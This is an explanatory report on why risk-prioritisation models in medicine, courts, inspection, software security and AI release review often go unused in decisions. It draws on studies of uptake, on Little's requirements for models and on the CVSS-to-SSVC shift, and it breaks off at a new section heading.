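# Why some risk-prioritisation models are built but never used in operational decisions

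## What a risk-prioritisation model does and what counts as using it

A risk-prioritisation model is any procedure, from a points table to a statistical model, that ranks or sorts cases by risk so that the most serious get attention first. The cases may be patients in an emergency department, families known to a child welfare agency, restaurants due for a hygiene inspection, flaws in a company's software or AI systems awaiting release. Organisations build these models because they have more cases than their staff can examine. They already triage, meaning they quickly sort cases to decide which get closer examination or faster action, and they hope a model will make the sorting more accurate and consistent.

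Many organisations build a risk-prioritisation model and then make decisions much as they did before. The implementation gap is the difference between having a model and having it change decisions. The gap can be wide even where the software runs every day, because staff can see a score without acting on it. Whether an organisation uses its model therefore depends on which decision the model is meant to inform and whether a different score would change that decision.

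### Inputs, score, cut-off and list

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes a simple model of this kind, the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which Pennsylvania's criminal courts have had since July 2020. Its inputs are facts about a defendant, including age, gender, number of prior convictions and type of offence. Each fact adds points according to how strongly it is associated with later reconviction, so a defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age and one over 49 gets none. The total, from 0 to 18, is classed as low, typical or high risk. Judges do not see the score. For defendants at low or high risk, they see a small box with the words "Additional Information", which is a suggestion to order a background report from the probation department. For everyone else, the box shows "NA".

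This model is meant to inform only the decision whether to order the report. The state's sentencing commission expected the reports to help judges find candidates for alternative sentences, so the score would influence the sentence indirectly, through the report. Ordering a report still counts as an operational decision, meaning one that commits staff, money or a release date, because probation officers have to write it.

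Medical models have the same parts in a more statistical form. Researchers use past patients with known outcomes to estimate how much weight each sign or test result should have, then combine the weights into a probability. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, note that a model needs a cut-off if it is to influence decisions, and that the cut-off should balance the likely benefit of acting against the likely harm. Some organisations instead rank cases and work down the list until they run out of time. This avoids the problem that a fixed cut-off can produce more cases than staff can handle, but in a busy week it leaves serious cases further down the list untouched.

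Cowley and colleagues also describe the main stages a medical model should go through. Its builders first derive it from one set of data. External validation then tests the model on data from people or places other than those the builders used. Finally, an impact assessment examines whether using the model changes decisions or outcomes. A model can do well in the first two stages without changing any decision or outcome, because those stages only measure how good its predictions are.

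### Four grades of use

People may ignore a score, consult it, cite it afterwards to justify a choice, or follow it by rule.

The Pennsylvania instrument belongs to the first grade. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff, and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored it. The commission also found no effect on sentencing in its initial analysis. The interview sample is small, as only 17% of the judges approached took part. But those who agreed probably know more about risk tools than their colleagues do, which makes Pruss's finding harder to dismiss.

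Someone who consults a score weighs it with everything else they know, and it may change their decision very little. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a randomised study, physicians judged written patient cases before and after seeing a model's prediction of the patient's risk of death. They changed 1.3% of their recommendations on advance care planning (a discussion of what care the patient would want if seriously ill) and 0.7% of those on referral to palliative care. For the patients with the poorest prognosis, they had already recommended advance care planning in 98% of cases, so the prediction could hardly increase that share.

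A score can also change what people do without improving outcomes. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) reports two studies, at a hospital in Utrecht, of a model that estimates a patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. In the first, a randomised trial with 79 physicians and over 12,000 patients, one group of physicians saw the estimated risk on screen during the operation. They gave more preventive drugs than their colleagues, but their patients were sick no less often. The hospital then reintroduced the model with a treatment recommendation added to the estimate, and both prescribing and outcomes improved. The second study only compared the periods before and after this change, and most of its physicians had already taken part in the trial and heard its results, so the recommendation may not account for all of the improvement.

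Citing a score after a decision is harder to detect, because the file looks the same as if someone had consulted the score beforehand. *Organisational capacity and its relationship to research use*, a study of six Australian health policy agencies, uses the term "tactical" for research brought in after a policy decision to justify it. Christen and Conteh (2021), in *How are mathematical models and results from mathematical models of vaccine-preventable diseases*, looked for the effects of vaccine models that global health organisations had commissioned. They interviewed seven modellers and six employees of such organisations, and could not trace any specific decision to a specific piece of research. The organisations mostly used the estimates to demonstrate accountability and raise funds. The estimates also had a slower influence, as staff who had seen the figures many times came to take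 for granted which vaccines matter most. This is a weak form of consulting, and a study that looks only for traceable decisions will miss it.

Under the fourth grade, the organisation inspects or tests every case above the cut-off because a rule requires it. Such rules often allow overrides, in which the person in charge departs from the score's recommendation. If staff can override without restriction and often do, the organisation is only consulting the score, whatever its policy says.

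Greater use of a model is not always better, because an organisation that follows a poor score by rule can do more harm than one that ignores it. Pruss recounts that a sentencing tool in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Judges systematically departed from it, which limited some of the harm and some of the benefit.

### Four conditions for changing a decision

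A score can change a decision only if it arrives before the decision is made, if it points to a different choice from the one staff would have made anyway, if someone has the authority to act on it, and if there is capacity to act.

**Timing.** A delay of hours can matter in sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Many US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of patient record software, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after the onset of sepsis, and the median lead time was 0 minutes. The Houston hospitals were using the first version of the model, although Epic had released a revised one in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues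 (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four health systems against a stricter benchmark, the moment when clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. When the new version correctly flagged sepsis, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that moment, depending on the site, so the timing problem looks fixable. But many of the alerts were false, and someone has to check them. At a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

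An accurate model may only repeat what staff already suspect. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained a model on the billing records of 42.9 million hospital stays. Those records list what clinicians did on the first day, such as ordering a test, but contain no test results. The model scored 0.89 at predicting death in hospital, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A published model with access to full medical records had scored 0.95. Much of the accuracy of such models may therefore come from clinicians' own suspicions, as reflected in the tests they order. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different hospitals and patients, but a model meant to guide clinicians should at least clearly outperform one that uses only records of what they did.

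In 2016 the City of Boston gave its restaurant inspectors lists that mixed their own priorities with the top picks of two algorithms. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) found about 50% more violations, weighted by severity, at the algorithms' picks than at the inspectors' own. The simpler algorithm, an average of each restaurant's past violations, did about as well as one that also used online reviews. The inspectors had the authority to decide which restaurants to visit, and they went to 61% of their own top picks but only 31% to 32% of the algorithms'. They may have had good reasons, such as fairness, since the algorithms more often picked restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. But the published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), concludes that the overrides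 did not improve outcomes. The researchers also interviewed 55 departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable authority over such choices.

Response capacity is the staff, money and legal power available to act on the cases a model ranks highest. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) analyses the effect of limited screening capacity mathematically. If an agency wants to reach a share β of the population and can screen a share α, the model's value is the fraction of the target group that is among the people screened. When α is smaller than β, even a perfect model finds only α/β of the group. An agency that wants to reach the poorest 5% and can screen 1% will therefore miss at least four in five of them.

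The paper then compares the gains from better predictions with the gains from more screening. It assumes that outcomes and prediction errors follow a normal distribution, and it measures a model's quality by the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. When that share is between 15% and 85%, and α is no larger than β, a small increase in screening helps at least as much as an equal increase in the share explained. Most current systems explain about 20%. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed the same pattern. Costs can reverse the conclusion, since an extra caseworker may be far more expensive than a better model. The calculation also covers only finding people, not whether the agency has any help to offer them.

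### A worked example

Suppose a company has 100 systems due for release and a team that can review 20 of them. Staff find a serious hazard in 25% of reviews when they choose the systems themselves, and in 35% when they take systems from the top of a model's list.

| How the team fills its reviews | Serious hazards it can expect to find |
|---|---|
| 20 by staff choice | 20 × 0.25 = 5 |
| 15 by staff choice, 5 from the model's list | 15 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.35 = 5.5 |
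| 20 from the model's list | 20 × 0.35 = 7 |
| 28 by staff choice | 28 × 0.25 = 7 |

The model can add at most two hazards to the team's count. If it fills only a quarter of the places, the team gets a quarter of that gain, or half a hazard. That is too small to notice, because chance alone moves the count by about two in either direction from one round of reviews to the next. A manager who compared the rounds could easily decide that the model was worthless. If the five systems that staff accept are ones they would have picked anyway, there is no gain.

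The last row shows the effect of hiring instead. Eight more reviews chosen by staff would match full reliance on the model, provided that the extra reviews are as productive as the first 20. That assumption is optimistic if staff already start with the most worrying systems.

These figures all count hazards found. If the company's engineers can repair only four hazards before the release date, finding seven instead of five helps only if at least one of the extra two is worse than one of the four they would otherwise have repaired. If the reports arrive after the release, or if findings never change a release, there is no gain in any row.

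### Two settings and four explanations

Most of the evidence on unused models comes from public services such as hospitals, courts and inspectorates. They handle thousands of cases and usually learn the outcomes, so researchers can check both the predictions and the decisions. These agencies know that it is difficult to make risk management part of daily work. In a survey of US state transport departments for the National Academies' *Risk Management at State DOTs* (2025), 33 of 44 respondents put a process for building risk management into existing work among their top three needs.

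The other setting is the companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Before a release, they have to decide which severe risks to track, which models to test in depth and whether the results should hold the release back. They rely mainly on pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy on which severe risks they test for and what they do about the results. They make a few large decisions a year, and most of the harms that worry them have not happened yet, so they have no long record of outcomes from which to derive a score. The company that runs the tests also bears the cost of any delay.

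Four explanations for unused models recur in both settings. The model may predict the wrong thing, such as who will come to harm when staff need to know whom they can help. Its users may disregard it because they distrust it or have aims that the score leaves out. There may be nobody with the power, staff or money to act on the highest-ranked cases. Or the organisation may have built the model for another purpose, such as satisfying a legal requirement or a funder. More than one explanation can apply to the same case. Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a sentencing tool in 2010, the commission had to deliver one, and the judges who received it ten years later told Pruss that it was useless.

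## How often such models go unused

Nobody knows what share of risk-prioritisation models goes unused. Organisations seldom announce that their staff have stopped using a model, and researchers who publish one seldom check whether it was used. The best evidence comes from medicine, because medical models appear in journals, where other researchers can sample them and follow them up.

### What became of 109 clinical models

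*External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 109 papers, published between 1995 and 2020, that each presented a new clinical prediction model. Such a model is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. The researchers screened the 5,821 later publications that cited these papers for external validations and impact assessments. They also asked the models' developers whether anyone had used the models in patient care.

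Researchers had externally validated the models from 18 of the 109 papers (17%) after publication. For eight of those 18, every validation involved a member of the original team. Only one model had an impact assessment, which consisted of two studies done six and eight years after the original paper. Both studies paired the model with treatment advice for each level of risk. Both reported better outcomes, though neither allocated patients at random.

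The team received replies about 34 papers. For 17 of them, the developers reported consistent clinical use, past or present, in the kind of patient the model was meant for. The median number of sites was five, and the middle half of the answers ranged from one to 347.

Only four of the 17 models in use had an external validation after publication. Two of the 17 had one in the original paper, so clinicians were using at least 11 models with no published test on outside patients. None of the 17 had an impact assessment, and the one model with a published assessment was not among them. A model that passes its checks can still go unused. Validated models had 2.7 times the odds of being used, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 22, so the sample is too small to show whether validation makes a model more likely to be used.

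The estimate that half of the models are in clinical use is uncertain, because the builders of 75 of the 109 models did not reply. The share for all 109 depends on how many of those 75 one assumes are in use.

| Assumed use of the 75 models without a reply | Models in use | Share of all 109 |
|---|---|---|
| None in use | 17 | 16% |
| Half as common as among models with a reply | about 36 | 33% |
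| As common as among models with a reply | about 55 | 50% |
| All in use | 92 | 84% |

The true share of models in use is probably below one half. Developers whose models are in use have more reason to answer such a survey, and some may overstate uptake. However, some developers may not know that a distant clinic has adopted their model. Arshi and colleagues found that models whose developers replied were similar in methodological quality and validation rate to those whose developers did not, but this does not show whether they were used equally often.

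"Consistent clinical use" is also a broad measure, because it covers clinicians who only glance at a score as well as those who act on it. Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument, though largely ignored, might have counted as used under an equivalent measure for courts.

The 17% for external validation is more reliable, but it may be too low. In earlier tests, citation searching found only 20% to 54% of the relevant studies. The team searched two databases and checked references by hand to reduce this problem. An earlier study of selected models from before 2010 found that 38% were validated within ten years, compared with 16% in the random sample.

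### How many models there are

The same team estimated the total in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (2025). They screened 10,660 randomly chosen papers out of 5.7 million search results. The models in the 109 papers all used regression (a standard statistical method for weighting predictors), and the team found another 113 papers whose models used other techniques, such as machine learning. They applied the share found in each year to that year's search results, which gave about 148,000 papers presenting a new model between 1995 and 2020, about 83,000 of them using regression. Extending the trend to the years from 1950 to 2024 brought the total to nearly 250,000. This may be too low, because the search terms date from before the boom in machine learning.

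With so many models published, even a low rate of use means that many have been used. If the rate in the first row of the table holds for the 83,000 regression papers, clinicians have used roughly 13,000 of these models somewhere, most of them probably without an outside test.

Some non-use is also unavoidable. If ten teams publish models for the same decision, a clinic needs only one and will leave the other nine unused, however good they are. A high share of unused models is therefore weaker evidence of waste than it first appears. The greater worry is that the clinic has little basis for choosing among them. Most such models have no external validation, partly because funders favour new models over tests of old ones, and only 37 of the 109 papers gave the complete formula.

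### Counts that rely on published reports

Other reviews record how far each model had progressed by the time of publication. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) graded 1,263 studies published between July 2020 and June 2024 on a nine-step readiness scale, where step 5 is external validation and step 9 is routine use. About 74% of the studies got no further than building a prototype, and another 24% reached external validation. Only 25 studies, or 2%, installed the model in a working unit, and in five of those the staff did not see its output. None reached routine use.

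The share of studies with an external validation rose from 14% in 2020 to 34% in 2024, but the share that went beyond validation, toward installing the model, rose only from 1% to 3%.

The gap between this 2% and the half that model builders reported to Arshi and colleagues comes partly from the method. If a hospital adopts a model but never publishes a paper about it, a review of papers will class the model as a prototype. None of the 17 models in use in the random sample had a published impact assessment, so a search for such studies alone would have missed them all. But part of the gap may be real. Intensive-care models often need a live feed of patient data, while a doctor can work out a score from a points table on paper. Many of the studies were also recent, so their models had had little time to spread.

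*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) covers only models that had reached the clinic. Among 1,872 publications, 37 described such models, 56 in all. Only 27% of the models had been externally validated, close to the four in 17 from the survey of model builders. Only 13% had been updated since installation, although a model's accuracy can decline as patients and treatments change. The paper's definition of reaching the clinic is loose, because it includes models that the builders had put on a website. These make up 32% of the total, and such a website may have no regular users.

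Models that recommend where to put clinics, ambulances or health workers show a similar pattern, though they rank places rather than people. Davila-Pena, Scaparra and den Hertog (2026), in *Optimization-based strategic planning for geographical healthcare accessibility in developing countries*, reviewed 56 studies, each with a case from a real country. They classed about 79% as proofs of concept only. In eight studies, the builders had worked closely enough with health workers or officials for the model to have practical potential. In four, there was evidence that the results had influenced real decisions.

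Those four cases differ a great deal in strength:

- São Paulo's ambulance service adopted an expansion plan based on the research, despite initial scepticism, and both response times and costs fell substantially.
- Two of the studies concern the same charity's health programme in rural Liberia. The first appeared as the programme was starting and gives no results from the field. The second describes the recruitment and placement of health workers, and reports that staff had difficulty making the changes the model suggested.
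- In the fourth, a charity that runs clinics along African transport routes installed the software at its headquarters. The study does not report whether this changed anything in the field.

Only the São Paulo study documents a clear effect on the service. The review could also undercount the models in use, because a ministry may have adopted one of the 44 proofs of concept after the paper appeared. That seems unlikely to have happened often, because in 20 of the 56 studies the builders had no contact with officials, health workers or patients, and in 21 more the contact ended once they had defined the problem and gathered data.

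### Where nobody has counted

A lack of reported use is most easily mistaken for a lack of use when nobody has followed up. *Health research priority setting in selected high income countries* (Bryant, Sanson-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 11 exercises in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States that had set priorities for health research, using surveys, workshops and sometimes formal scoring. None of the exercises systematically assessed its outcomes or its effect on policy or practice. The review lists whether the exercise met its aims as "not reported" for nine and "not clear" for one. In the remaining one, an Australian breast cancer centre used its list to draft its own strategy. The funders of the other ten may have followed their lists closely or set them aside. The review is evidence that organisations do not check whether their priorities are used, but not that they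 fail to use them.

The evidence on British general practice comes from expert judgement. According to PHG Foundation's *Risk prediction tools in primary care* (2026), which introduces a policy briefing, developers are producing plenty of good risk tools, but very few reach clinical practice and nobody systematically evaluates those that do. THIS Institute's *Bringing modern risk-prediction tools into primary care*, which summarises the research paper behind the briefing, also reports that most tools are never used. Neither gives a number. The researchers reviewed policy reports and academic work on technical barriers, then held a workshop with 22 experts, including family doctors, regulators and software developers. A companion study, *Enabling digital multifactorial risk assessment in primary care*, drew on 12 earlier reviews and listed 15 barriers, among them poor links to patient record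 software. This work set out to explain why tools fail to reach practice, so it assumed that they do. The experts are well placed to know, but the documents all come from one project, so they do not independently confirm one another.

### Failure rates for AI projects in business

Journalists and consultants often quote much higher failure rates for AI projects in general. These rates would be a poor measure of non-use even if accurate, because a project can fail before it produces a working model, and a company may count a finished model as a success even if its staff ignore it. The best-known figures also have little evidence behind them.

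The claim that 85% of AI projects fail began as a forecast. In February 2018 the research firm Gartner predicted that through 2022 about 85% of AI projects would deliver "erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge, as Engineering News reported in *CIOs plan to implement AI, but should focus on learning*. The International Institute for Analytics, in *On AI Deflate Both the Positive and Negative Hype*, notes that the forecast cited no data and that a later white paper presented it as a failure rate. There was little experience to measure at the time, since 4% of chief information officers in the survey that Gartner (2018) published with the forecast had put AI into operation. Eight months later, Gartner's *70 Percent of AI Projects in Digital Commerce Are Successful* (2018) reported that about 70% of 307 organisations called their projects very or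 extremely successful. All of them were already using or piloting AI, and they were judging their own work.

People attribute an 80% failure rate for AI projects to RAND, a US research organisation, but ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* makes clear that RAND was citing other people's research. For its own study, RAND interviewed 65 experts about why projects fail, which cannot establish how often they fail.

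In August 2025, an MIT report was said to show that 95% of AI pilots fail, and technology shares fell (Kahn, 2025). Wiblin (2026) found that the 95% included companies that had never run a pilot. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful operation, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Success also required a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a tool that staff used every day could count as a failure. The report drew on 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, and Wiblin estimates that the 5% represents two or three companies. The four people who wrote it were all working on the kind of AI product it recommended.

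A more recent survey gives a much lower rate. PC Gamer's *Research suggests AI infrastructure projects are worth the investment less than 30% of the time* reports Gartner's finding that one in five AI projects in IT infrastructure and operations fail. If fewer than 30% are worth the investment, about half neither fail nor pay for themselves. Systems that run without anyone relying on them would probably fall in this group, but the published figures do not separate them from useful systems that cost too much. Many of the projects also have little to do with risk prioritisation. According to Gartner (2026), managers most often saw failures in software meant to repair faults or run workflows by itself.

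## The view that unused models answer the wrong question

The counts of unused models do not show who is at fault. One view is that staff often have good reason to ignore a model, because it ranks cases by something other than the question staff have to decide. If so, training staff to trust the model, or ordering them to follow it, would make their decisions worse.

Suppose a clinic has one place left on a treatment programme and two patients who want it. A model correctly estimates the first patient's risk of a heart attack at 60% and the second's at 20%. Treatment would lower the first patient's risk to 58% and the second's to 8%. The model ranks the first patient higher, but treatment would lower the second patient's risk by 12 percentage points and the first's by only 2. The doctor needs to know who would gain most from treatment, which the model doesn't predict.

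### Little's complaint and his six requirements

John Little of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a 1970 paper by complaining that managers "practically never use" management science models, which are mathematical models for running organisations. He looked back on this "protest paper" in *Comments on “Models and Managers”* (2004). During the 1960s the field had turned towards mathematical theory, and a shrinking share of its journal papers reported models that an organisation had used. Little and his colleagues had spent those years building marketing models with managers at several large companies.

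Little saw four obstacles to using models. Good models were hard to find, because many published ones left out the things a manager can control. Good estimates of the numbers in a model were even harder to find. Managers did not understand the models, so they fell back on very simple reasoning, often about one factor at a time. Most models also omitted key parts of the problem, often because nobody had credible measurements of them. Only the third concerns the managers themselves, and his solution to it was also to change the model.

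He proposed that models for managers should meet six requirements. The table applies them to an imaginary model that ranks a city's restaurants for inspection.

| Requirement | Little's reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | People understand it | The score is an average of past violations, which an inspector can check by hand |
| Robust | It does not produce absurd or inconsistent answers | One bad visit does not send a new café to the top of a list of thousands |
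| Easy to control | The manager can see what each input does | The chief inspector gives complaints more weight and sees which restaurants move up |
| Adaptive | Conditions change | Each week's inspection results update the list |
| Complete on important issues | The builder and the manager have to face the real decision | The score takes account of how many people eat at each place, even if inspectors have to estimate the number |
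| Easy to communicate with | The manager can put questions to it | The chief inspector asks for a list that two inspectors can finish and gets it at once |

These requirements can conflict. A plain average is simple, but it is not robust for a café with only one visit on record. Little also asked for both completeness and simplicity, and he reconciled them by leaving out whatever did not matter much to the decision. He thought the drive for completeness most distinguished his approach from earlier practice. Where data were missing, he accepted a manager's estimate, such as how far sales would fall if the company stopped advertising, while many academics at the time used only what was in a single consistent database.

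### Sun Microsystems and the funding of HIV programmes

Managers at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, made much the same complaint a quarter of a century later. *Decision-Analytic Approaches to Operational Decision Making* (Chávez, 2013), an insider's account written in the mid-1990s, describes their disappointment with a series of mathematical planning models the company had paid for. They felt the models gave "sophisticated answers to the wrong problems". The models left out features of the business that the managers thought important, and the managers distrusted the results because they did not understand the inputs. Some consultants had suggested that the models were too difficult for the managers, many of whom had trained as engineers.

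Chávez's own first attempt also failed. He explained decision analysis, a formal method for making choices under uncertainty, to Sun's planners, and one replied that this was "caviar and champagne" when they needed "bread and water". He then read product specifications and meeting minutes, and started again from a decision the company faced about how to position its stock of parts for a new line of workstations. Sales and marketing disagreed about demand. Salespeople earned bonuses for beating their targets, which gave them a reason to forecast low, while marketing staff tended towards optimism.

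For each department, Chávez drew a diagram of the factors behind its forecast and assigned them probabilities. The salespeople's diagram split existing customers by operating system and by whether they were technical or commercial users. The diagrams made it possible to challenge a forecast. If the agreed assumptions implied, say, 8,000 sales to existing customers, a salesperson who forecast 20,000 in total had to explain where 12,000 sales to new customers would come from.

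Chávez reports that other product teams began to adopt the method. But he was describing his own unfinished work, he could not disclose what Sun decided, and he does not compare decisions made with and without the diagrams. The case is better evidence of why managers rejected the earlier models than of how well the replacement worked.

Many model builders are not closely involved in decisions. In Brookings' *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (2020), a paper on AI prediction in national security, one expert says, "We do our models but then throw them over the wall," and adds that the builders do not know of specific cases in which a model changed policy.

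Models for dividing HIV budgets, which usually seek the greatest gain in health, have met similar criticism. Lasry, Carter and Zaric (2008), in *S4HARA*, cite a study of developing countries which found that policy makers often think modelling "answers the wrong questions or suggests unrealistic solutions". Lasry, Richter and Lutscher (2009), in *Recommendations for increasing the use of HIV/AIDS resource allocation models*, explain how this happens. Models often find the best result for a single decision-maker, but donors, governments, charities and local groups with different aims share the real decision. Most models also assess each programme as if it ran alone, although a town usually runs several at once and they may strengthen or weaken each other. Where there are no data on a high-risk group, modellers may borrow figures from the general population, which can make a worthwhile programme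 look like poor value.

Their example of an unrealistic solution is needle exchange, the supply of clean needles to people who inject drugs. It is among the first programmes that such models recommend, but until 2007 a federal spending law barred Washington DC from paying for it out of local taxes. A ranking with needle exchange at the top therefore did not help the city's officials spend their budget. Lasry and her co-authors advise builders to let users enter such limits, and to calculate the best split of the budget both with and without them. The split with the limits helps officials divide this year's money. Comparing the two shows how much health is lost because of the restriction, which is useful to anyone lobbying against it.

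The 2008 paper applies this thinking to a clinic in kwaDukuza, South Africa, which spent about US$750,000 a year on six HIV programmes. The researchers built a spreadsheet tool that records which influences, such as donors, government or religion, push each programme up or down, then calculates a better split of the budget and marks where those influences conflict with it. The calculation raised condom distribution from 1% to 15% of the budget, and the prevention and treatment of infections that exploit a weakened immune system from 43% to 71%. The other four programmes, including antiretroviral drugs, would have shrunk from a combined 56% to 14%. Since donors and charities were promoting antiretroviral drugs, the researchers recommended showing them the results and urging them to pay for treating the infections as well. This is more practical than a list of percentages, but the paper uses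 the clinic only to illustrate the tool and does not test whether anyone would follow it.

The evidence that HIV models went unused because they fitted badly is also limited. The 2009 paper found only one published account of intended users dropping a particular model. Those users were community planning groups, who neither understood the model nor accepted its results.

### Accurate predictions that mislead

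In medicine, critics fault both the questions that models address and the quality of the answers. Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2026) review 12 obstacles in *The Enemies of Reliable and Useful Clinical Prediction Models*, grouped under context, data, design and analysis, and scientific culture. They judge the state of the field to be poor, arguing that researchers develop many models with weak methods and do not evaluate them, so the models have little effect on care. They want fewer and better models, and more money for validation, impact assessment and implementation.

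Even an accurate prediction can mislead a doctor who is choosing a treatment, so better methods would not fix every model. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call this problem "causal blind spots". A model learns from past patients, whose outcomes already reflect the care they received. Suppose a hospital has always sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where few of them died. A model trained on its records would predict a low risk of death for such patients. A doctor who sent them home because of that prediction would take away the care that had kept their risk low.

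*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and still predict well after a hospital has started using it, so checking its accuracy later may not reveal the harm. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients because the model predicts they will do badly, more of those patients die and the predictions come true. The paper therefore recommends judging models by their effect on treatment decisions and patients' outcomes.

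Even where the predicted risk is the right quantity, a doctor still has to know how high it must be before acting. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, call choosing this threshold a key challenge in bringing a model into clinical use. In the simplest case, treating someone who has the disease brings a benefit B, and treating someone who does not causes a harm H. If p is the probability of disease, treatment is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p > H / (H + B). The threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 50% if the two are equal. A patient with a 30% risk should therefore be treated in the first case but not in the second. If a model reports only "30%", the doctor has to work this out and may not have time during a consultation.

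### One software flaw under two systems

Computer security is a fuller example of a redesign, because its specialists have both a severity score and a newer system built around the decision. Newly published software flaws get a number in a shared catalogue called CVE, and the count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). No organisation can fix every flaw at once, and for years many sorted them by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10.

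An attacker might be able to exploit a flaw in a file-transfer program over the internet, easily, without a password and without a mistake by a user, and gain full control of the machine. Version 3.1 of CVSS scores such a flaw by adding two numbers. Ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89, with one multiplier for each of the four facts about the attack. Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87, because the attacker can read the data, change them and shut the system down. The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or more are "critical".

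A flaw's published CVSS score is the same whether or not anyone is exploiting it, and whether the affected program manages a hospital's records or sits on a forgotten test machine. CVSS has optional adjustments for these circumstances, but each organisation has to make them itself. The score also does not indicate who should act or how soon.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is designed around the action to be taken. It is a decision tree, a series of questions whose answers lead to a recommended action, and it comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its own version in November 2022. The tree described in CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* has five inputs: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether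 attackers can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, how far the organisation's essential work depends on the software, and how badly the public could suffer. The four outcomes are Track, Track*, Attend and Act, each with instructions for staff.

The imaginary flaw scores 9.8 throughout, but its outcome changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | CVSS score | SSVC outcome | What CISA recommends |
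|---|---|---|---|
| No known attacks; the software supports essential work | 9.8 | Track | Fix it in the normal update cycle |
| Attacks under way; the software matters little to the organisation or the public | 9.8 | Attend | Involve supervisors and fix it sooner than normal |
| Attacks under way; the software supports essential work | 9.8 | Act | Involve senior leaders and fix it as soon as possible |

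Organisations can also build different trees for different decisions. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes one tree for deciding how far to get involved when someone reports a flaw and another for deciding whether to publish information about it. A fact can matter in only one of these trees.

In June 2026 the US government adopted this approach for its own systems. A 2019 CISA directive had given civilian agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days for those rated high. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the new directive tells agencies to go by real-world risk instead of CVSS severity. It sets deadlines by four factors: whether the affected machine is exposed to the public internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of those known to have been exploited, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether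 it gives them partial or total control. If the imaginary flaw meets all four conditions, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade.

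The directive deliberately concentrates on the edge of the network. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026), CISA reasons that attackers already inside a network mostly rely on valid passwords and badly configured systems. Ranking flaws would do little to stop them, and the agency recommends other measures, such as stronger login checks.

A model with more inputs needs more data. VulnCheck, a security company, says only 45.8% of catalogued flaws have SSVC data, which leaves agencies to work out two of the four factors themselves for the rest. VulnCheck offers an automated alternative, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. But *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, also warns that the information may be incomplete or hard to verify, and calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic".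 Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting them, so it is too early to know whether they can. A notice from FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, sets the same date for suppliers of those services.

CVSS scores still circulate widely. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST has stopped routinely adding its own severity score to each flaw in its national database because submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST now relies on the score from whichever body issued the CVE number. Companies outside the government can keep sorting by that score, since the directive does not bind them.

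### Does a better fit lead to more use?

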